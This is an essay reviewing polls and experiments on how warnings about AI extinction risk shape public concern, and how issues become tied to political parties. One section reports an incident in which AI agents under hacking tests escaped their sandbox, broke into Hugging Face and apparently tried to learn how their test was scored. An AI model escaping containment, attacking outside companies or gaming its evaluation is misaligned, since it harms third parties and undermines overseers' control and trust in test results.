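The polls are consistent with either few or many people changing their minds. YouGov found 43% of respondents concerned in both November 2023 and June 2025. Out of 100 people, everyone could have held the same opinion at both dates, or all 43 who were concerned could have stopped worrying while 43 of the other 57 started. Concern dipped to 36% in between, which suggests that at least seven stopped worrying and at least seven started or resumed, sampling error aside.

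To find out, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, starting before they had heard much about AI, and record what they heard first. It is too late to do this properly for most American adults, and few people asked in 2026 will accurately remember a video from 2023. But YouGov keeps its panel members' earlier answers, and weights its polls by the party they named months or years before, so it may be able to find some of the 20,810 people who answered its question in April 2023 and ask them again.

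## What experiments on messages have found

Polls can measure how many people fear extinction from AI, but not which messages caused that fear. A few researchers have tested warnings about AI in randomised experiments. Others have asked a single group for its opinion before and after a message, or asked people to pick the best message from a list. Those last two kinds of study are cheaper, and they have produced most of the striking numbers.

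### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. The experiments tested whether talk about extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation, as critics often complain. The first was run eleven days after Kross published his post.

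Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, all about catastrophe, all about present harms or all about benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in quality of writing.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of that size would result if about one reader in four moved up by a point and nobody else moved. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which mixes capability with likelihood, since someone can think AI capable of killing everyone without thinking that it will. They noticed the problem and asked about likelihood and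 impact separately in the later experiments.

Reading about catastrophe seems to have reduced concern about present harms at most slightly. In the first experiment, that concern rose a little among people who had read about catastrophe. In the second, such readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The range of uncertainty around that third result, calculated from the published figures, includes a fall of about 0.2 points but not one as large as 0.42.

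People in every group also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, including those who had just read five headlines about catastrophe. A campaigner can therefore make people more worried about extinction without making it their main worry about AI.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, accepts this as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the effect on funding and regulators' attention remains an open question. Committees have limited time for hearings, so they find it harder than individual readers do to attend to two concerns at once.

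Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. A commenter on *Paper Summary*, a post about Alexia Georgiadis's early test of warnings on Americans and Dutch people, cautioned that Prolific's users are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology and gender, which addresses part of this problem. Participants read the headlines and gave all their ratings in one session, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

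### A sentence or an article

Much shorter messages have had very little effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested single sentences on 1,936 Americans in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. One sentence said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. The other said that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Participants read one sentence, both in random order, or neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a score for support from 0 to 4.

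The average was 2.50 for people who read neither sentence, 2.59 for those who read only the hopeful one, 2.41 for those who read only the frightening one, and 2.55 for those who read both. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant. People who read both averaged close to people who read neither, as in Chong and Druckman's experiments on competing frames, but each sentence alone had so little effect that there was little for the other to cancel.

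Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people pictures. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but support was lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening sentence appeared beside menacing AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. This is awkward for honest outreach, because Shah would not want the audience to come away thinking of killer robots from films.

Whole articles have had larger effects. In May 2024, researchers had some Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, others a matching article on its benefits, and a control group only a definition. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, while the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation, but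 the article on benefits did not reduce it.

The same experiment came close to testing Kross's appeal to caution. The researchers asked people whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI, and agreement rose by 0.31 points among those who had read about risks. But the article was about errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots rather than extinction. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't remove equally impatient people from the control group, which had no article to read. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore be due to patience rather than the article.

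### People who sat through the argument

Wilson, whose historical argument for outreach came up at the start, also ran a small experiment, described in *Effective AI Outreach*. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts that he had found useful in arguments with sceptics, then asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. He scored the answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned". The times in the table include time spent answering the questions.

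| Text | Average time | Average change in concern |
|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 |
| AI takes its goals literally and seeks power to achieve them | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 |
| An analogy between humanity and an eight-year-old child | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 |
| A story about gradually losing control of AI | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 |

Overall, 79% said they were more concerned and 2% said they were less. The story did best, although Kross expected a detailed story to be the riskier choice. The text on experts, the closest to his own message, came second and took less than half as long to read. Only 25 people read each text, so differences of this size could easily be luck.

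The 79% is also fairly weak evidence. Wilson gave participants three answer options for becoming more concerned and only one for becoming less concerned. He had no control group, and a fifth of the participants were his friends and family. He describes the effect on concern as moderate, but the statistic he cites measures how much the effects of the four texts differed, not how much reading any of them changed people's concern.

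Asking people for the same rating before and after they see a message is better than asking them whether it changed their minds. *AI X-risk in the News* reports such tests on real media items. Concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after an item from *The Economist*. The post suggests that trusted sources may persuade more, which is plausible, but the items also differed in content. People who answer the same question twice within minutes can also guess what the researcher hopes to see.

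The best-documented test of a long argument took place at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. In both surveys, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies continued largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

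| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

(The total includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject.)

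The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most people didn't change their answer. The headline result is a larger rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges rather than naming a figure, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean gives a better idea of how far the audience moved.

The results for newcomers and experts come from very few people. Nine newcomers moved up and none moved down, but if one newcomer in ten normally moved down after such a talk, about a fifth of groups of 15 would still contain no one who moved down. Only two experts moved, so there is little to explain, but Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing might find human values easier to grasp.

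The table is not good evidence for the pessimistic argument, even though the people who had already heard a lot were the hardest to move. They had not arrived with dismissive views, and familiarity had no significant relation to what people believed before the event. Those who knew the subject well had probably heard most of what Soares said, and an argument you have already taken into account shouldn't change your estimate again. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they knew.

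The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and 57% of those who answered both surveys already put the chance at 40% or higher before the talk. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 can't be matched to a second one, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. Others may have given higher figures because they had just heard a speaker who wanted them to. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. There was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people who reported the results.

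### Which warning would make you act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wanted to know which messages would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

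The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. On average, a person saw each message three or four times. A theme scores well if people often pick its messages as the most compelling and seldom as the least, and it scores about zero if they do both equally often.

Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about extinction ranked last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to the oldest respondents and to Trump voters, which suggests that large or unfamiliar catastrophes can interest conservatives.

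This method only ranks the six themes against each other, so one would come last even if all six made people eager to act, and one would come first even if none did. It can't show whether a warning about extinction is better than saying nothing. It also relies on people to predict what would move them, and nobody had to sign or send anything.

Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One message about mental health, a short story about an AI therapist, did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme, which scored about zero without it. Perhaps three other messages about extinction would have done better. The success of the jobs theme is doubtful for a different reason. In focus groups, people cared a lot about AI taking their jobs but rarely saw it as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

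Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, suggest that messages about extinction fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with anything unlike their own experience. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to warnings about AI. The first explanation fits badly with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about catastrophe made catastrophe seem more possible to people, which shouldn't happen if people shut out reminders of death.

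The third explanation has more evidence behind it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot. They call such data limited, and people search for many reasons, but an event that parents could imagine happening at home seems to have raised more interest in regulation than experts' statements did.

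### The Hugging Face story

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when they escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Engagious, an American research firm, happened to be testing messages at the time. In its focus groups, people turn a dial to show how they feel, moment by moment, about what they hear. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, one in late July and one in August, each with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

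In the first round, the script's reason for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run three of the leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Between the rounds, the full story of the Hugging Face incident came out, and Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the story made future dangers plausible to both groups, when talk of them had earlier seemed like scaremongering.

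The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then told the Hugging Face story, described catastrophes that people might cause with AI or that AI might cause by itself, and finished with proposals for regulation. Engagious had expected that starting with present problems would earn enough trust to make the future ones believable. In the first round this was not enough, and the script needed a real case.

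This is suggestive, but it isn't an experiment. Between the rounds, Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Any of these changes might have helped, and so might three more weeks of news about AI. The summary gives no scores or numbers of participants. To isolate the effect of the story, Engagious would have had to randomly assign groups to hear about either Hugging Face or the three men, in the same week and with the rest of the script unchanged.

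The incident shows that AI agents can break out of a test and attack an unrelated company. But if METR is right about the agents' aims, they were not trying to seize power, and a speaker who leaves this out invites the audience to imagine they were. The audience still needs a reason to think that more capable agents with badly chosen aims would do something much worse.

### Why the results seem to conflict

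An audience at Harvard became more worried after hearing the case that AI could cause extinction, while a national sample put extinction at the bottom of its list. Both results can be true, partly because the studies make different comparisons. If a message about jobs raises people's willingness to act by three points and one about extinction raises it by two, a before-and-after study will find that the extinction message works, even though a ranking will put it last.

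The audiences also differed. People in Cambridge gave up an evening to hear an hour of argument and objections, whereas the respondents in the ranking were paid to compare short messages they had not asked for. The studies' results might differ much less if the same people got the same amount of material.

More important, the researchers measured different things. Kestin and Soares mainly measured belief, by asking people how likely they thought catastrophe was. *AI X-risk in the News* and Wilson asked about concern. Support for a policy is different again, and so is willingness to act on that support. A message can raise one of these without changing the others. Someone who becomes convinced that the chance of extinction is 20% rather than 5% may be much more frightened but not know which law to ask for, or may know which law they want and still never write to anyone about it.

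Support for regulation doesn't seem to depend on fear of catastrophe. Engagious tested six proposals, including government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", and people supported them in the first round whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation". In Wilson's experiment, 25 people read the story about losing control. Of these, 24 became more supportive of regulation but only 21 became more concerned, so at least three became more supportive without becoming more concerned.

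Agreement that the danger matters may mean even less. Before the Harvard event, 93% of the matched participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. A message could hardly raise a figure that high, and agreeing commits people to nothing. In The Argument's poll, few of the voters who expected extinction even named AI among their top issues.

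The experiments suggest that warnings about extinction usually make people think it somewhat more possible, at least for a few minutes. There is much less evidence that the warnings make people act, and it comes from people's guesses about their own behavior. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people signed a petition for responsible AI, which would be better evidence than another rating scale, but their article gives no result for it.

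### What the listeners understood

None of these results addresses Shah's complaint that outreach would leave people deluded, because people can be very concerned and still be deluded. Engagious found that the Hugging Face story reminded people of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and the *Terminator* films, and thought this gave people a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films leave audiences thinking of AI takeover as something for superheroes to deal with. Neither team set out to check what people believed about the actual danger after hearing the message.

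The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes asking people to define AI in their own words before and after they read a definition. Beforehand, some described AI as a computing method, and others as a sentient being that acts on its own. The two best definitions made people more likely to understand that AI detects patterns in data, and less likely to talk about it as sentient or conscious. About a fifth of participants said their understanding had changed.

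A few plain sentences improved people's understanding of AI, which is a little evidence that a message can be simple enough for a mass audience without misleading it. But those sentences were about how AI works, not about extinction, and a warning might undo the improvement if listeners conclude that only a conscious machine would want to kill them. Somebody should give people a warning like Kross's, ask them to explain the danger in their own words, and count how many get it roughly right.

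### Order, delay and rival messages

None of these studies tests the first premise of the pessimistic argument, that the first message people hear fixes their opinion. Almost all of them gave people only one side of the case and measured the effect immediately.

The closest attempt to test the effect of order is in Bingaman and colleagues' study, where one group read both sentences, some starting with the hopeful one and others with the frightening one. The researchers reported only the group's combined average. Anyone with the data could compare the two orders, but they would probably learn little. With about 236 of the group's 473 people in each order, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.2 points or more, and even the gap between people who read only the hopeful sentence and people who read only the frightening one was 0.18.

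Engagious tested an optimistic script making the other side's case, and reports that people didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy. But the same people wrote the case for safety and chose the case against it. A script by someone who thinks the danger is nonsense and is good at ridicule might have been more convincing. Engagious doesn't appear to have tested the claim that the companies are exaggerating the danger to sell their products, which Kross feared people had heard first.

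### An experiment on first impressions

A direct test would need two sessions a month apart and a final survey about two months after the second. Researchers would randomly assign people to five groups. In the first session, some would watch a short video dismissing the danger, some an honest warning, and others something unrelated. The last column of the table gives made-up results for concern on a scale from 0 to 10.

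| Group | First session | Second session | Final concern (made up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unrelated | Unrelated | 4.0 |
| B | Unrelated | Warning | 5.0 |
| C | Dismissal | Unrelated | 3.6 |
| D | Dismissal | Warning | 4.4 |
| E | Warning | Dismissal | 4.7 |

B − A is what the warning does to people who have not seen the dismissal, and D − C is what it does to people who have. The share of the warning's effect that the earlier dismissal destroys is therefore

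1 − (D − C) / (B − A)

With the numbers in the table, this is 1 − (0.8 / 1.0), or 20%. If a first message fixed opinion, the warning would have no effect on people who had seen the dismissal, so D would equal C and the result would be 100%. A result near zero would mean that an honest campaigner lost very little by arriving second. D and E saw the same two videos in opposite orders, so comparing them shows whether going first helps. In the example, it helps by 0.3 points.

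The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the warning still raises concern by a quarter of a standard deviation at the final survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the dismissal cancels this whole effect, the researchers would need about 500 people in each of groups A to D. To have the same chance of detecting that it cancels half, they would need about 2,000 in each. With a fifth group of the same size, about 10,000 people would have to stay to the end, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited altogether. If the effect faded further, the experiment would need many more people or a more persuasive video.

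Finding people who have not yet heard a first message would be harder than finding the money. A question used by the Existential Risk Observatory, which surveys public awareness of the danger, could help. According to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the group asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next hundred years, and counts them as aware if they list AI. The question doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't suggest the answer. But someone who leaves AI out may have heard about the danger and dismissed it, so the researchers would also have to ask, at the end, what people remembered hearing before. After the news of 2026, they might do better to study teenagers, or people in a country where the press has covered the subject less, though the results might then not apply to American adults.

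The scripts for the dismissal and the warning should each be written by people who believe them, and each side should be allowed to point out errors in the other's script. The researchers should ask only half of each group for an opinion after the first session. Chong and Druckman's work suggests that people hold on to a frame if they used it to form a judgment, so a survey straight after the first video could create the effect it was meant to measure. Comparing the two halves would show how much the effect depends on having already formed an opinion.

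The final survey should measure belief, concern, support for policies and action separately. Answers about belief depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one survey the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagree about whether the difference arose because the second version included examples of very unlikely events or because it asked for odds instead of percentages. Everyone in the experiment should therefore get the same question, in the same form, with no examples. To measure action, the researchers could link to a real petition and count how many people sign it.

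The experiment would also be more realistic if half of the people due to see the warning in the second session could choose between it and the unrelated video. If those who had seen the dismissal chose the warning less often, their first impression would last partly because it kept them away from the warning, even if the warning worked on everyone who watched it.

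## How an issue comes to belong to a party

Most of the experiments on messages about AI gave people an argument and asked what they thought, but in politics many people look first at who is making the argument. A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters use instead of studying the issue themselves. Americans have had party cues on abortion for decades, but on a new issue they have none until someone signals where a party stands.

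It is often hard to see why an issue ended up with one party rather than the other. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why people's beliefs about sex should predict their beliefs about the size of the military. Perhaps both follow from some deeper principle, or perhaps people adopt the opinions of whichever party they already like. The second explanation doesn't account for how the party came to hold those opinions. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it could be by luck.

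### Ten worlds

Macy and colleagues recruited 4,581 people in the United States, half Democrats and half Republicans, for two experiments with parallel worlds like those in the song experiment. In the simpler one, they randomly divided 2,271 people among ten worlds and asked their opinions on 20 statements about unfamiliar issues "that might become future controversies". In eight of the worlds, people could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. The statement appeared in blue for Democrats, red for Republicans, and purple if neither party was ahead. Each answer could change what the next person saw. In the other two worlds, the control group, every statement was purple and nobody knew what anyone else thought.

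The researchers looked for statements on which people had few settled opinions, though people had some on every statement in the pretest. The article mentions eleven of the twenty issues: robot lawyers, a ban on cryptocurrencies, gas engines, genetic information, foreign tax policy, licensed jurors, great books, students' character, obedience, group loyalty, and whether life will be better in 100 years. Robot lawyers are the closest to AI, and none of the eleven is about a danger to humanity.

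The partisan gap on a statement is the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agree with it. In the control worlds, the gap averaged 10 points among people who identified strongly with their party and 8 among the rest. In the worlds with colours, it averaged 29 and 21.

The direction of these wider gaps often differed between worlds. In one world, most Democrats agreed with the statement about students' character and most Republicans disagreed, while the reverse was true in four others. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more likely to agree in some worlds and Republicans in others. If you picked a statement and two of the eight worlds at random, the chance that different parties favoured it was 49%, about the same as a coin toss.

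In one world, Republicans were for great books, obedience and gas engines, and Democrats were for robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. A commentator there could easily have explained that Republicans value tradition and Democrats trust technology and credentials. That explanation would have sounded plausible, but it would not have fit the positions the parties took in another world.

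The first ten people to answer had a lot of influence. The party gap among them had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The gap in the control worlds, which measures how much a statement appeals to each party on its own merits, predicted the later gap less well. The article gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. Since 0.18 is about the square of 0.43, 0.43 is probably correct.

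### When an early lead lasts

An example with made-up numbers shows how a gap between the parties can grow and still be a matter of luck. Suppose that, without any cue, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans agree with a statement. If it appears in blue, agreement rises by 10 percentage points among Democrats and falls by 10 among Republicans. If it appears in red, the reverse happens. The last two rows start with a statement that Democrats like much more than Republicans do.

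| Agreement without cues | Party with the early lead | Democrats who then agree | Republicans who then agree | Does the lead last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% and 48% | Democrats | 62% | 38% | Yes |
| 52% and 48% | Republicans | 42% | 58% | Yes |
| 65% and 35% | Democrats | 75% | 25% | Yes |
| 65% and 35% | Republicans | 55% | 45% | No, Democrats overtake |

A natural gap of 4 points becomes a gap of 24 in one direction or 16 in the other, and either will usually sustain itself. But the colours can move the gap by only 20 points, so they can't reverse a natural gap of 30.

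*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar rule for crowds choosing between two options. A crowd can settle permanently on the option that appeals to it less if people become much more likely to choose an option when it goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead. This jump must be larger than the difference in people's chances of choosing each option when both are equally popular. In a reanalysis of three experiments with parallel worlds, one of them on political preferences, crowds generally corrected themselves where the jump was smaller than that difference.

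The display Macy and colleagues designed made a large M more likely, because a statement turned fully blue whether Democrats were ahead by one point or forty. They argue that this is realistic, since people usually know which party backs something but not by how much. It also means we can learn little from the experiment about issues on which people can see that the parties barely differ.

Their other experiment shows how to weaken the effect. People saw the same colours, but before giving their own opinion they had to pick the most likely reason for their party's position and then predict which party would favour the statement in a separate survey. The best predictor could win $100. The researchers expected the prize to make people pay more attention to the colours, but 38% of predictions went against the colours. The control worlds now predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first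 ten people did (0.42), probably because thinking about reasons drew attention back to the statement.

In real politics, the first people to take a position are seldom a random group of strangers. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) describes parties as coalitions of narrow interests that want particular policies and please voters only as much as they must to win. If so, an industry or a union with something at stake may decide which party takes up an issue. Macy and colleagues have good evidence that voters could accept either arrangement, but not that both are equally likely.

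### A label on a welfare plan

Experiments on party cues test the next step, in which supporters adopt their party's position. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave 79 students a fake newspaper report about a welfare plan. Some were liberal Democrats who favoured welfare, and the others were conservative Republicans who mostly didn't. One version of the plan paid a family with one child nearly $800 a month and added food stamps, housing, day care and college tuition. The other paid $250 a month and ended for good after 18 months. No real American programme was more generous than the first version or stricter than the second.

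Some students read that 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the plan, and the rest read the reverse. All the students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Supporters in Congress | Plan | Liberals' rating | Conservatives' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Generous | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Democrats | Strict | 5.70 | 3.00 |
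| Republicans | Generous | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans | Strict | 2.55 | 4.86 |

In Cohen's experiment, students who weren't told the parties' positions chose as you would expect, with liberals preferring the lavish plan and conservatives the harsh one. Those preferences reversed when students were told that Democrats backed the harsh plan and Republicans the lavish one. Students who knew the parties' positions said they had read just as closely as the others, and they remembered about as many details. They also said their party's opinion had influenced them only a little, and much less than the details of the plan. Cohen concluded that knowing the parties' positions had changed what students took the plan to be, including which values they thought it served.

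This result is dramatic, but the sample was small and unusual. Cohen picked committed partisans, and few real bills split Congress so neatly. The report also quoted a politician from each party, so students got arguments along with the cue. When Cohen gave 29 liberals only the percentages, their average rating of the generous plan fell from 5.20 without a cue to 4.07, close to neutral, when Democrats opposed it. A similar group that also read the quotations had averaged 3.20. With so few students the difference could be luck, but the politicians' arguments may have caused part of the effect.

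Following a party can be reasonable. Someone who has no idea whether a plan would help poor families can sensibly ask what people who share his values think of it. But he makes a mistake if he has a good argument in front of him and ignores it.

James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested this in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). They gave people strong or weak arguments about oil drilling and about the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. They also told some people that the parties were far apart. Those people sided with their own party even if the argument for its position was weak, and felt more confident in their opinions. The others tended to side with the stronger argument. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), which compares people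 with language models, likewise describes the split along party lines as appearing only when the parties were presented as far apart.

Other experiments leave more room for argument. Adam Berinsky asked 4,019 American adults about military intervention in South Korea. Describing both parties as supporting intervention rather than opposing it raised people's own support by 12% to 22%, while changing the reasons and likely casualties had a smaller effect, of 5% to 12%. Ben Tappin, Berinsky and David Rand (2023) then tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 issues, telling some people that Donald Trump or Joe Biden, whichever led their party, disagreed with the message. The leader's opinion often moved them more than the message did, but the message still moved them about as much as it moved people who hadn't heard the leader's opinion. This is hard to reconcile with Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus,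 unless a single leader's opinion polarises people less than a description of two sharply opposed parties.

Telling people to think harder doesn't seem to help much. In a study described in NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, but encouraging them to think made no measurable difference. For *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook asked people about an energy law. According to Pate and colleagues, those who expected to justify their party loyalty moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion answered much like people who got no prompt. The prize game may have worked better because it gave people a specific question to think about.

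Voters also follow their parties outside the laboratory and outside the United States. *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* found that Finnish voters' preferences shifted with two welfare reforms begun by the parties they supported. Nonpolitical loyalties can have a similar effect. In *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, people chose a candidate based on trivial characteristics, and the candidate then revealed a randomly chosen opinion on a controversial question. Median agreement with the right-wing view was 56 among people whose candidate held it and 39 among those whose candidate opposed it. Among Democrats alone, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

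Views on an issue can also change which party people identify with, and *policy basis of group sentiments* cites evidence of this for culture-war issues. A voter who cares a great deal about an issue may leave a party that takes the other side, but most voters won't care that much about an issue they have only just heard of.

### Climate change

Climate change was not clearly a partisan issue in the United States in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1992 he signed the United Nations treaty on climate change, and the Senate approved it. In July 1997 senators of both parties voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.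 That year, Gallup found that about half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun.

The parties' leaders then moved apart in public. Bill Clinton's Democratic administration spent that autumn promoting what became the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, while industry groups and many Republicans opposed it. The dispute got heavy news coverage. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after it and found that national opinion had hardly changed, but strong Democrats and Republicans had moved further apart. George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Al Gore, the Democrat he had defeated, presented the film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of warming had begun, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans.

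Leaders took sides, the news reported it, and voters followed. This order doesn't prove that the leaders caused the split, because politicians also watch their voters and donors. But in 1997 there was little disagreement among voters for politicians to follow.

Researchers dispute which side's cues did more to increase scepticism. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright emphasise the conservative movement, whose think tanks published doubts about the science. Republican politicians then took up those doubts. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think that Democrats' own messages mattered more. Their paper *Party Cues in the News* combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage, and found that cues from Democratic politicians were especially closely associated with the rise of scepticism, including among Republicans. On this account, Republican voters kept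 hearing Democrats call for action and took the opposite side.

The evidence from news coverage is hard to interpret, because Democrats were most vocal in the same years in which their opponents were best organised. Merkley and Stecula's experiment on party cues helps, but it can't recreate twenty years of news. The coloured statements are also ambiguous. Republicans who saw a blue statement learned both that Democrats liked it and that their own side liked it less, so they may have been following their party or avoiding the other one. If Merkley and Stecula are right, an issue's most energetic supporters can tie it to one party without meaning to, even if the other party says very little.

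### Before and after an issue has a side

An issue is still open when most people couldn't guess which party supports it. Pollsters can check this by asking people to guess. This is a better test than the partisan gap, which was about 8 to 10 points even in worlds where nobody knew what either party thought. Cohen expects party cues to matter most when people can interpret a proposal in several ways and when it bears on what their party stands for. So a party can claim an unfamiliar question about regulation more easily than it can claim a consumer product.

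An issue comes to belong to a party when the parties' leaders visibly and consistently differ on it. One senator probably can't cause this alone if others in her party publicly disagree with her. Bolsen and colleagues found that how much party influenced people's opinions of an energy law depended on whether the law had supporters in both parties. Mixed support made a difference, but complete consensus did not. To keep an issue from becoming partisan, a campaign therefore needs several prominent allies in each party, and the public needs to hear from both groups about equally often.

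News about public opinion can help to close it too. In *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023), Eli Holder and Cindy Xiong Bearfield showed people charts of invented poll results. Charts that separated Democrats from Republicans moved people's own opinions towards those of the group shown, so such charts can widen the gap they show. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) argues that stories about a bitterly divided public make people more moderate on the issues but more hostile to the other party. Both could be right, because a Democrat learns from a chart what other Democrats think, but learns from a story about division mainly that politics has become unpleasant. Both effects are bad for an issue that needs support from both parties.

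An issue can become partisan even when the danger threatens everyone and is already killing people. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans' willingness to wear a mask or get vaccinated depended on whether their own party supported it.

Some of the damage from politicisation can be undone. In experiments by Toby Bolsen and Druckman on fracking and carbon nanotubes, which Pate and colleagues summarise, politicised claims about the science lowered people's support for the technologies, and both warnings and corrections raised it again. But those warnings and corrections addressed a particular claim about the evidence, and a correction won't help much if a voter understands the evidence but objects to the people who keep citing it.

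Party leaders can change their own supporters' minds much faster. Macy and colleagues cite an example from the political scientist John Zaller. In 1971 President Richard Nixon, a Republican, imposed wage and price controls, which his party had long disliked, and ordinary Republicans abruptly came to support them. The parties have since reversed their positions on free trade and other issues. But after a reversal, the parties may still disagree, having only traded positions. For the issue to stop dividing them, leaders of the party that rejected a position have to accept it, and the other party must not abandon it in response.

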